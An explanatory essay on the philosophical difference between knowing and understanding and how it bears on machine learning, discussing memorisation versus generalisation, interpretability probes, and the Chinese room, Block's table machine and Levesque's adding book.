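# Knowing and Understanding in Machine Learning

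## What it means for a machine to have the right answer

A machine can give correct answers about a subject without any grasp of why they are correct. Philosophers distinguish knowing a thing from understanding it. The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems answer many questions correctly and researchers disagree about what those answers show. Two simple systems from *Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrate the problem. Both predict how far a dropped object falls. One holds a table of measured distances for certain times. The other computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second near the Earth's surface.

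Two systems can predict how far a steel ball falls, one using a formula and the other a table of past measurements. For a fall of two seconds, the formula gives ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres. The table also gives 19.6 if someone timed such a ball carefully and air resistance made little difference, so nobody could tell the systems apart from these answers. They differ at 2.5 seconds if the table has rows only for whole seconds. The formula gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres, and the table gives nothing. Averaging the rows for two and three seconds would give 31.9 metres, more than a metre too far, because a falling object keeps speeding up.

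What does the formula have that the table lacks, and could anyone discover it from the answers alone? The same questions arise for every larger system. Even with this simple pair, people could disagree about which one understands more.

### Knowledge and its grounds

The table holds truths, but whether it knows them depends on what knowledge requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, in which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses. Suppose William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know the coin would land tails. Few philosophers now think these three conditions are sufficient, because a justified belief can still be true by accident.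 For example, thirsty travellers might mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock.

There are two main views of what justifies a belief. The first is that the person has reasons or evidence in mind and could, at least in principle, give them. The second is that the belief was produced by a process that yields mostly true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward this second view in 1979, and David Armstrong had earlier compared a reliable belief to the reading of a good thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the ordinary cases in favour of the process view: people regard beliefs that come from sight or memory as justified, and those processes usually lead to the truth, whereas wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to falsehood and justify nothing.

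The two ideas conflict when people are reliable but cannot say why. A practised chicken-sexer can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot cite any grounds. If reliability is enough for knowledge, she knows which chicks are male. Laurence BonJour drew the opposite conclusion from an imaginary clairvoyant, Norman, whose power never fails but who has no evidence that he has it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and the process that produced it is reliable, but it seemed plain to BonJour that Norman has no justification for holding it. Defenders of the process view have several replies, including that only faculties with the right developmental history count, and the debate continues.

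If justification requires reasons, neither a thermometer nor a table of distances can have it, because neither can give reasons. If it requires only a reliable process, both can have it, as long as the instrument and the measurements were good. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they can produce reasons on request, but those reasons may have had no part in producing the answer.

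Requiring belief for knowledge is also awkward, since philosophers disagree over whether present AI systems have beliefs. A looser sense of "know" helps. If someone asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who reply "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Most philosophers who accept this looser sense still regard the stronger one as the real subject of their theories. For a machine, then, "knowledge" can mean a truth that the system stores and can reliably retrieve, though whether this counts as knowledge is disputed.

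### Understanding

A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing almost nothing about why it is raining or what rain consists of. Understanding involves grasping more at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand how engines work. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others.

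As a working definition, understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, shown by the ability to handle new and altered cases. The formula for falling objects, for example, relates distance to time, so that doubling the time quadruples the distance. It also includes gravity, so it can be used on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 metres per second squared and an object falls 3.2 metres in two seconds. A table of measured distances would need a new measurement for every row. The definition leaves open whether understanding is the grasp itself or the ability to handle the cases, and philosophical accounts disagree on this.

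The feeling of having understood is different from understanding, and a poor guide to it. Most people think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil found that they are often badly wrong. So whether a machine understands in the working sense is a separate question from whether it has feelings or experiences, and the formula and the table still differ even if neither system feels anything.

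Chen and colleagues report that earlier philosophers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but some recent ones think that consciously imagining a thing may be essential to understanding it. For example, a person can learn that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but feel that they understand this only after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. This may be a deeper grasp of the same fact, or a kind of understanding that is impossible without conscious experience. The dispute is unresolved, and tests of how a system handles new cases provide no evidence for either side.

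### How a language model comes by its answers

A person put the answers into the table and the rule into the formula. Nobody does that with a neural network, the kind of program that language models are built on. "Neural networks have numbers inside them; we call them weights," the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. The weights start out random. To train a network to find tumours, researchers feed it hundreds of medical images that they know contain tumours and hundreds that do not. When its output is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights a little, and over many rounds the outputs improve. Whatever the network learns is stored in its weights.

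A language model learns from text in the same way. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage involves billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a foundation model, a broadly trained network that developers can adapt to many tasks.

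One way to adapt a general model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a model on a large collection of X-ray images. Chatbot developers fine-tune on examples of instructions and good responses, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that a computer can verify as correct. Next-token prediction is therefore only part of the training a model has received by the time the public uses it.

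Training can succeed through memorisation, where a network stores particular training examples so that it can reproduce them, or through generalisation, where it learns something that yields correct answers to cases outside the training data. Large language models do both. People have prompted them to emit passages of their training text word for word, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that the same models solve tasks for which they had few or no examples.

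A single correct answer seldom shows whether a model memorised it or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later prints the right digits may have stored the string, or it may have learned to multiply. Training two models, one with the text and one without it, can distinguish these cases. If only the first does well on the text, it memorised the text, but if both do well, they generalised. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) treats this comparison as more rigorous than checking whether a model can reproduce a passage. However, training a large model twice is expensive.

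There is also a limit to how much a network can store. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any success had to come from storage. They measured a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. They also mention a modern model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. If the ceiling holds at that size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of the text. Compression would let it store more of the text, but not nearly all of it. Such a model cannot be a table of everything in its training data, although it has ample room for the answers to popular test questions.

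### Testing from outside and from inside

The usual check for generalisation is a held-out test, in which researchers set aside part of their data before training and test the system on it afterwards. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose the table of distances had a row for every tenth of a second up to three seconds, and filled the gaps by averaging. It would answer any question about a time within that range to within about a centimetre, and a held-out test drawn from the range would hardly distinguish it from the formula. A question about the distance after ten seconds would distinguish them, because the formula gives 490 metres (ignoring air resistance) and the table has no row anywhere near that time. A test like this, whose cases differ in kind from the training data, is called an out-of-distribution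 test.

Both sorts of test are hard to run cleanly on language models because the training data are vast and often secret. Published test questions leak into the data, so a model may already have seen a question that is supposed to be new. Altering a familiar question helps. In a classic psychology puzzle, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the task is to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, passed. Keller and Eisenmann recount that when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still answered as if the label had misled the person.

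Language models can fail a familiar puzzle about false beliefs when it is altered so that the bag in the story is transparent. The altered version looks like a memorised puzzle, and Ullman concluded that models that fail it probably cannot represent other people's beliefs. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared when the question included an explanation of what transparency implies. Perhaps the models could represent beliefs well enough but lacked a fact about transparent bags. A failure on an altered case is good evidence that something is missing, but it can take further tests to find out what.

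Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity by training a probe, a simple predictor, to extract some fact from it. Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model, recorded the activity in its middle layers, and trained a probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. The probe was right 94% of the time on unambiguous statements it had not seen. The network therefore contained the information in a form that a very simple method could extract. The probe's accuracy does not by itself show that the network uses this information.

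To find out how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to change its internal activity and see whether the output changes as expected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", which it might have memorised from similar sentences or worked out by first identifying the state as Texas. The researchers located patterns of activity corresponding to Texas, and found the equivalent patterns for California by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas patterns and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

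This is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps, so the model seems to have both recalled the answer and worked it out here. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes.

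## A child who knows why the house burned down

A family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks why, and his parent, who has spoken to the fire officer, tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes this, it is true, and he heard it from someone trustworthy, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who presents this case in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009), concludes that the boy does not understand why his house burned down.

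The boy doesn't know the physics behind the fire. An electric current heats whatever it flows through, at a rate of I²R watts, where I is the current in amperes and R is the resistance in ohms. A sound joint between two wires might have a resistance of 0.01 ohms, so a current of 10 amperes produces 10² × 0.01 = 1 watt of heat, which is harmless. If the joint comes loose and its resistance rises to 0.5 ohms, the same current produces 50 watts, about as much as a soldering iron, and wood beside the joint can catch fire. An electrician knows this, but both the electrician and the boy would answer "faulty wiring" if asked what caused the fire.

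The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* follows Jonathan Kvanvig in separating understanding that something is so, understanding why it is so, and understanding a whole subject, such as electricity. Understanding that you have to meet Harold at two o'clock hardly differs from knowing it. The dispute over the boy is about understanding why the house burned down.

### The case against reducing understanding to knowledge

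According to an old view with roots in Aristotle, people who come to understand why something happened have simply learned its cause. Stephen Grimm calls this the traditional view in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* and quotes Peter Lipton's summary of what understanding adds: "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". On the usual reading, knowing the cause means knowing a statement of the form "p because q", in this case "the house burned down because the wiring was faulty". The boy knows this, so if nothing more were needed, he would understand the fire, but Pritchard thinks he plainly does not.

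Bradford Skow gives a similar example. Someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why, because they have no idea how acid does this.

Alison Hills gives an example from ethics. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone accepts both the verdict and the reason from a reliable authority. Asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, this person may have no answer. Hills thinks that understanding why requires what she calls cognitive control over the link between a fact and its explanation, which consists of several abilities. A person who understands why the house burned down can, more or less:

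- follow someone else's explanation of the fire
- explain the fire in their own words
- conclude from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely
- pick out the wiring as the explanation, given the fire
- draw such conclusions, and give such explanations, in similar cases.

The boy does badly on this list, though not uniformly. He can repeat "because of the faulty wiring", but he can't add anything if someone asks him to say more. He might follow a simple explanation from his parent ("the wire got so hot that the wood next to it caught fire"), and then he would have begun to understand. If he hears that the wiring at his school is faulty, he may well conclude that the school could burn down. That looks like success in a similar case, but he would say the same of a faulty wire that someone had already disconnected from the supply. His rule works only for cases very like the one he heard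 about, so if an overloaded extension lead set fire to a carpet, he would see no connection with his own house.

### Replies from the other side

Philosophers who think that understanding is a kind of knowledge have three main replies. One is that the boy may know less than Pritchard assumes. Grimm points out that the boy may not grasp the statement about wiring well enough to believe it. If "faulty wiring" means almost nothing to him, he has no belief about the cause and so no knowledge of it. But this reply depends on how the story is told. An eight-year-old may know what wires are, and that the ones in his house were broken, without knowing how a broken wire starts a fire.

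Grimm's second reply is that the boy knows the cause in one sense but not in another. In Grimm's arithmetic analogy, someone who accepts on a calculator's authority that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth but does not see why the sum must be 293, even if the calculator also displayed that the result was necessary. Similarly, a person can accept that q caused p, or can grasp how p depends on q. Grimm counts both as knowledge of the cause, but only the second as understanding. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, rejects this revised version too, and treats understanding as a cognitive achievement, something a person achieves through their own ability.

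That proposal also has a problem, because some understanding is very easy. A person whose tumble dryer has stopped can see that it is unplugged and understand at once why it stopped, without overcoming any obstacle or showing much skill.

The third reply is that the boy merely knows too little. Its best-known defender is Paulina Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, states Sliwa's thesis as the claim that someone understands why a thing is so if and only if they have enough knowledge of why it is so. On this view, the electrician differs from the boy only in knowing more about why the house burned down, and the boy may even understand the fire slightly. Kareem Khalifa similarly holds that to understand is to know a correct explanation. He accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial",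 since testing and comparing explanations is an ordinary part of coming to know one. Emily Sullivan adds that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes the ability to get the colour right if it changes.

Everyday speech gives this reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Grimm's objection that we normally say people understand why their eyes are watering if they know that they are chopping onions, although few could describe the mechanism. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, most everyday understanding would not count. The electrician's probably wouldn't either, at some depth, since explaining why a current heats a wire takes more physics than most electricians learn.

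Both sides also have to account for the fact that understanding comes in degrees. Knowledge is usually all or nothing, in that either you know that the wiring caused the fire or you don't. Sliwa and Khalifa can answer that understanding grows as a person gains more knowledge. Khalifa describes a spectrum from minimal understanding through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal. How much a person needs to grasp to count as understanding something depends on the setting. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. A primary school teacher would credit the child with understanding, but the members of an astrophysics seminar would not.

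The weak point of the third reply is the idea that more knowledge is always enough. Suppose the boy learned by heart twenty true sentences his parent taught him about current, resistance and burning wood. He might still be unable to put them together. Grimm cites a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not that the conclusion follows. Achilles adds another premise ("if those premises are true, so is the conclusion"), and the tortoise accepts that as well but still does not draw the conclusion. If Sliwa and Khalifa reply that the relevant knowledge includes being able to use the sentences together, then they and Hills expect much the same of the boy, and they disagree largely about whether to call that ability knowledge.

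### Questions about what would have happened

The philosopher James Woodward gives a more definite account of grasping a connection. As Chen and colleagues describe his view, "seeing" or "grasping" a connection means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Car mechanics who can anticipate what a change to an engine will do have this ability.

The boy can answer one such question. He knows that the house burned down because of the wiring, so he can infer that with sound wiring it would probably still be standing. He cannot say what would have happened if the family had switched off the electricity before going out, or if they had been using half as much current. The electrician knows that the loose joint would not have heated up without current, and that half the current would have produced 5² × 0.5 = 12.5 watts, a quarter of the heat, and perhaps no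 fire. Understanding the fire also includes knowing what would have made no difference, such as repainting the room next door.

Woodward's questions therefore explain why understanding comes in degrees, without settling whether it is knowledge. A person can answer more or fewer of them, over a wider or narrower range. Most people can answer more of these questions about onions than the boy can about the wiring. They know that their eyes will stop watering if they walk away from the chopping board, and that cutting up a carrot would not have made them water.

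Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a kind of compression. As Wei summarises the idea, people who understand something have a compact representation of its structure from which they can recover the information they need, instead of storing a long list of separate facts. Someone could memorise a list of dangerous arrangements, such as loose joints, frayed cables, overloaded extension leads and coiled-up heater cables, but might not recognise one that was not on it. The electrician can work out most of the list from the principles that current produces heat in proportion to I²R and that things catch fire when heat builds up faster than it escapes.

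The representation has to be compact, and its owner has to be able to work out the details from it. "Bad wiring is dangerous" is shorter than either principle, but nobody could tell from it which wires are bad. A physics textbook on the boy's shelf also does not help him if he cannot use it.

### Luck and the road to Larissa

The worry that someone can be right without a secure hold on the truth goes back to Plato's *Meno*. Plato asks why knowledge is better than true opinion, since a traveller with a true opinion about which road leads to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. His answer is that knowledge is tied down, whereas mere true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless tethered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that seems at first to go the wrong way. A traveller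 who has only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back.

In the dialogue, a person ties an opinion down by working out the reason for it, which sounds more like understanding than like knowledge in the modern sense. Several scholars of ancient philosophy, including Julia Annas and Myles Burnyeat, have argued that *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding". The boy has not worked out any reason. If a classmate insisted that lightning had struck the house, he could only repeat that his parent said otherwise.

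Modern philosophers mostly agree that a belief that is true by accident is not knowledge, but they disagree about whether understanding can be accidental. Kvanvig imagines a reader who picks up an accurate book on why the Comanche people dominated the southern plains of North America. Nearly every other book within reach is full of errors, and the reader could easily have chosen one of them. Many philosophers would say that this reader lacks knowledge. Kvanvig thinks the reader can still understand, because understanding depends on how a person fits true beliefs together, regardless of how they acquired them. If he is right, there can be understanding without knowledge. In a more extreme version, the book is wrong throughout and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth.

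Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, answers with cases in which luck seems to destroy understanding too. Someone slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking off a vase. By coincidence, the dog really is doing this in front of him. Albert has the right cause, but he doesn't seem to understand why the vase fell, since he could as easily have hallucinated a cat. In another case, Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer shatter a chestnut. The blacksmith usually heats the anvil so that the chestnuts burst from the heat just as the hammer touches them, but today he happened to leave it cold. Becky is right that the hammer shattered the chestnut, but she would have been wrong on almost any other day.

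Albert's case is the more convincing of the two. Becky did watch the hammer break the chestnut, so one can reasonably say that she understood what she saw. Pritchard and Hills take a middle position. They think a person can gain understanding through luck in their surroundings, as when someone happens to consult the only reliable source about a fire, but Pritchard denies that a person can gain it from a story that was meant to deceive and happens to be true. Experiments on how people apply the word "understanding" in such cases have given mixed results.

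Later writers disagree about this. Cristóbal de Losada, in *Understanding Requires Knowledge*, argues that Hills's position commits her to attributing understanding in some very implausible cases. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, defends the separation of understanding from knowledge, arguing that we should judge whether someone knows by the process that led to the belief, and whether they understand by what they have achieved.

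Linda Zagzebski also separates the two, because she thinks understanding is transparent to the person who has it. On her view, "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands", whereas people can know things without knowing that they know them. Grimm offers a counterexample. You find your refrigerator warm, notice that its cord is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped working. In fact it had a short circuit, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You would feel that you understood whether or not you were right. Zagzebski's claim is more plausible for understanding concepts, where there may be no hidden fact about the world to get wrong.

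### Whether one person can tell another

The boy was told the answer, and some philosophers think this is why he doesn't understand it. A person can pass on the knowledge that a train leaves at 4:15 just by saying so. Burnyeat argued that understanding is not passed on this way, since a teacher may understand diabetes and explain it well while the students still don't see how it works. For Zagzebski, this is because each person has to see it for themselves. Hills can add that understanding is an ability, and people don't learn to swim just by being told facts about swimming. She also uses the point to explain why it seems odd to take moral verdicts on trust, as in her example about meat.

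On the other side, Grimm notes that if you ask a friend why she is late and she says "traffic", you understand immediately, since you already know how traffic delays people. Similarly, an adult who heard the same sentence as the boy from the fire officer might understand the fire at once, because the adult already knew that faulty wires can overheat. If so, telling can produce understanding in listeners who have enough background. The need to see for oneself does not by itself rule out learning to understand from others, because people must also believe things for themselves and yet pass on knowledge all the time.

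Those who reduce understanding to knowledge need an account like this because knowledge passes so easily from one person to another. They can say that the boy received a small part of the understanding. Their opponents have to explain why "traffic" works so well as an explanation, and probably have to admit that the listener understands mostly because of their own abilities.

### Whether understanding has to be true

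Nobody can know something false, but it is less clear whether understanding can rest on falsehoods, because scientists deliberately use many of them. In a standard example, a block on a frictionless slope at angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, which at 30 degrees is 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 metres per second squared. Every real slope has some friction, and a modest amount (a coefficient of 0.1) reduces the acceleration to about 4.05. Still, students who learn the idealised version seem to understand sliding blocks better than they did before.

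Catherine Elgin argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023) that science gives us understanding through models, idealisations and distortions, so understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample that is slightly off the shade it stands for but still shows a customer what the colour is like. Angela Potochnik similarly argues that nature is too complicated for scientists to describe in full, so they get some causal patterns right and misrepresent the rest.

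Opponents accept that idealisations help but deny that the false part is responsible. Michael Strevens thinks that setting a quantity to zero is a way of saying that it makes no difference to what is being explained. On his view, students correctly learn from the frictionless plane that steeper slopes give greater acceleration and that the block's weight does not matter.

This works as long as the neglected quantity is unimportant. On a slope of 5 degrees, the frictionless formula gives an acceleration of about 0.85 metres per second squared, but with the same modest friction a block at rest would not move. Whichever side is right about truth, a person who understands sliding blocks through the frictionless plane also needs some idea of when to stop using it.

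### What a system would have to do

Little in these accounts depends on the subject being human, though philosophers devised most of them with people in mind. Suppose a system, human or not, correctly answers that faulty wiring burned down the house. To satisfy Woodward and Hills, it would also have to work out what would have happened with the power off or the current halved, explain the fire in its own words, and do the same for other kinds of fire. A test would need out-of-distribution cases, because the boy's crude rule gives the right answer in cases most like the original. It should also include changes that don't affect the outcome and cases where the system's usual simplifications fail.

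Wilkenfeld's account adds the condition that a system's answers must come from something much more compact than a list of those answers. Accounts of machine understanding differ on whether to include such a condition. Ability-based accounts focus on what a system can do, while model-based accounts focus on what it has inside.

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, the system's history also matters. A system that acquired a correct picture of electrical fires by chance during training might meet Kvanvig's standard for understanding but would not meet Grimm's. Chen and colleagues suggest that accounts of this sort could require internal representations with similar causal content instead of beliefs, which would avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs. Zagzebski's condition is the hardest to test for, since a system can easily produce the sentence "I understand" whether or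 not it does.

Understanding comes in degrees, so a single verdict on whether a system understands would also leave out a lot. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish between having a concept, connecting concepts into facts, and finding a principle that unifies many facts. A language model might do one of these on a given subject and not the others. In these terms, the boy has the fact about the wiring but not the principle that connects it with the fire.

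## Whether a table of answers could pass every test

A few more questions about the fire would show how little the boy understands. But suppose he had memorized a good answer to every question anyone could ask about it. More questions would then no longer show whether he understood the fire, and he might understand it no better than before. A machine that works this way, by pairing each possible question with a stored answer, is called a look-up table. Researchers have known since the 1950s that such a table could in principle pass any test of fixed length, but they still disagree about what this implies.

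### Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if, over repeated games, judges do no better than chance. In a BBC broadcast two years later, Turing added that a jury should sometimes face a real man, so that it could not simply answer "It must be a machine" every time.

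Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that Turing treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a thinking machine might be given away by its style. Shieber explains that people accept the test if they think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, and reject it if they think it is like a cold. Nobody can fake fluency through an hour of perfect conversation, but a boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because having a cold means having a germ and not just coughing.

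### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument on the germ side comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer questions like that much as a human reader would. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories.

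Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming characters are stories and questions. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

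Many researchers in AI answered that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole, with its rules, scratch paper and stored characters, might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that was not in him, and he still would not understand Chinese. If someone insists that he now contains two systems, one for each language, Searle answers that only the English one connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. (Whether text alone could supply that connection is a separate dispute.)

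Searle's reply moves too quickly from the man to the system inside him. A man could memorise the rules of a strong chess program, work through them by hand and beat everyone he met, without realising that the marks on his paper represented a game. It would be odd to infer that what he was doing involved no skilled chess. Chen and colleagues allow for this by treating a model and the person prompting it as a single system, whose understanding need not lie in either of them. Still, the systems reply shows only that Searle has not ruled out understanding in the room, and gives no positive reason to think there is any.

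### Block's machine

Ned Block made a narrower argument a year later in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Searle's argument covers every program, but Block's depends on one particular way of producing answers. Block accepts that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour are not intelligent.

Block first removes the judge from Turing's test, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considers a stricter standard, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply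 sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then describes a machine that meets this standard. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is huge but finite. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It never gives a senseless reply, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

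One objection is that the machine would know nothing of recent events. Block answers that Robinson Crusoe could be intelligent without knowing about them either. Another objection is that every computer program owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that if programmers build in general methods of learning and problem-solving, the results belong to the machine. His machine instead stores results the programmers worked out, so if it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it.

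A more serious complaint is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones is copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. Anyone who learned this would stop taking his play as a sign of intelligence, without changing the meaning of the word. The example is convincing up to a point, but Jones relays the moves of people who are playing at the time, while Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

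Block admits that he can't say much about what his machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing and suggests that it has something to do with applying general principles. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, makes it unintelligent. One obvious behavioural difference is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour. Block's answer is to build a larger machine, and his critics have objected most strongly to its size.

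### Adding twenty numbers from a list

Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaces Chinese with a task simple enough to calculate. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person has a book, Book A, with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and after the twentieth the person reaches the correct sum and copies it out.

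Nobody would say that this person is adding, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries to cover every list of twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit numbers if zeros can come first, and each number added to the list multiplies the possibilities by 10¹⁰, which gives (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. The more usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms makes the problem worse. Storing only some of the sums does not help much. With 10²⁰ entries, about the limit of what engineers could build when Levesque was writing, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in the book would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

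Book B explains how to add the numbers in a few pages. It has a table of 100 entries for adding single digits, and rules for going down each column and carrying. To add 47, 38 and 26, for example, the person looks up 7 + 8 = 15, works out that 15 + 6 = 21, writes down 1 and carries 2. The next column gives 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 11, so the answer is 111. Adding twenty ten-digit numbers by Levesque's rules takes 600 look-ups in this table.

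Levesque thinks that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they do not realise that the marks are numbers. His reason is that the person takes the numbers apart and combines the pieces by a method that would extend easily to longer lists. The size of the small table does not matter much, since using a version with 10,000 entries is just addition in base 100, two digits at a time. He concludes that no real book could give the right sums without making its reader add, and he asks why anyone should believe that Searle could fake a conversation in Chinese if faking is impossible for a task this simple.

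The arithmetic rules out Book A, but it is less clear that Levesque has answered Searle, who never claimed that his rules were a list of answers. A person can also know how to add without understanding addition. Like many schoolchildren, someone who had learned Book B by rote could not say why the extra digit moves to the next column, or how to change the rules for numbers in base eight.

### How long a conversation could a table survive?

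Shieber applied the same reasoning to Block's machine. A judge sees only a sample of a machine's replies and wants to know how it would do in conversations that never took place. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of many darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, if a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would do so in more than 75% of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

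A table therefore needs entries for a large share of all possible conversations, not just the ones in the sample. Shieber estimated how many bits the universe could hold by allowing one bit for each of the smallest volumes that physics seems to permit. He got 10¹⁸⁴ and rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the number of plausible conversations doubles with each character. It passes 10²⁰⁰ after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the number of plausible conversations would exceed that at 800 words.

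*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for the time a signal needs to cross such a large store, which reduces the limit from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about nineteen words.

These limits assume that the questions come from the whole range of possible conversations. If a judge asked only common questions, a much smaller table might go undetected for much longer. Language models are large enough to store such a table.

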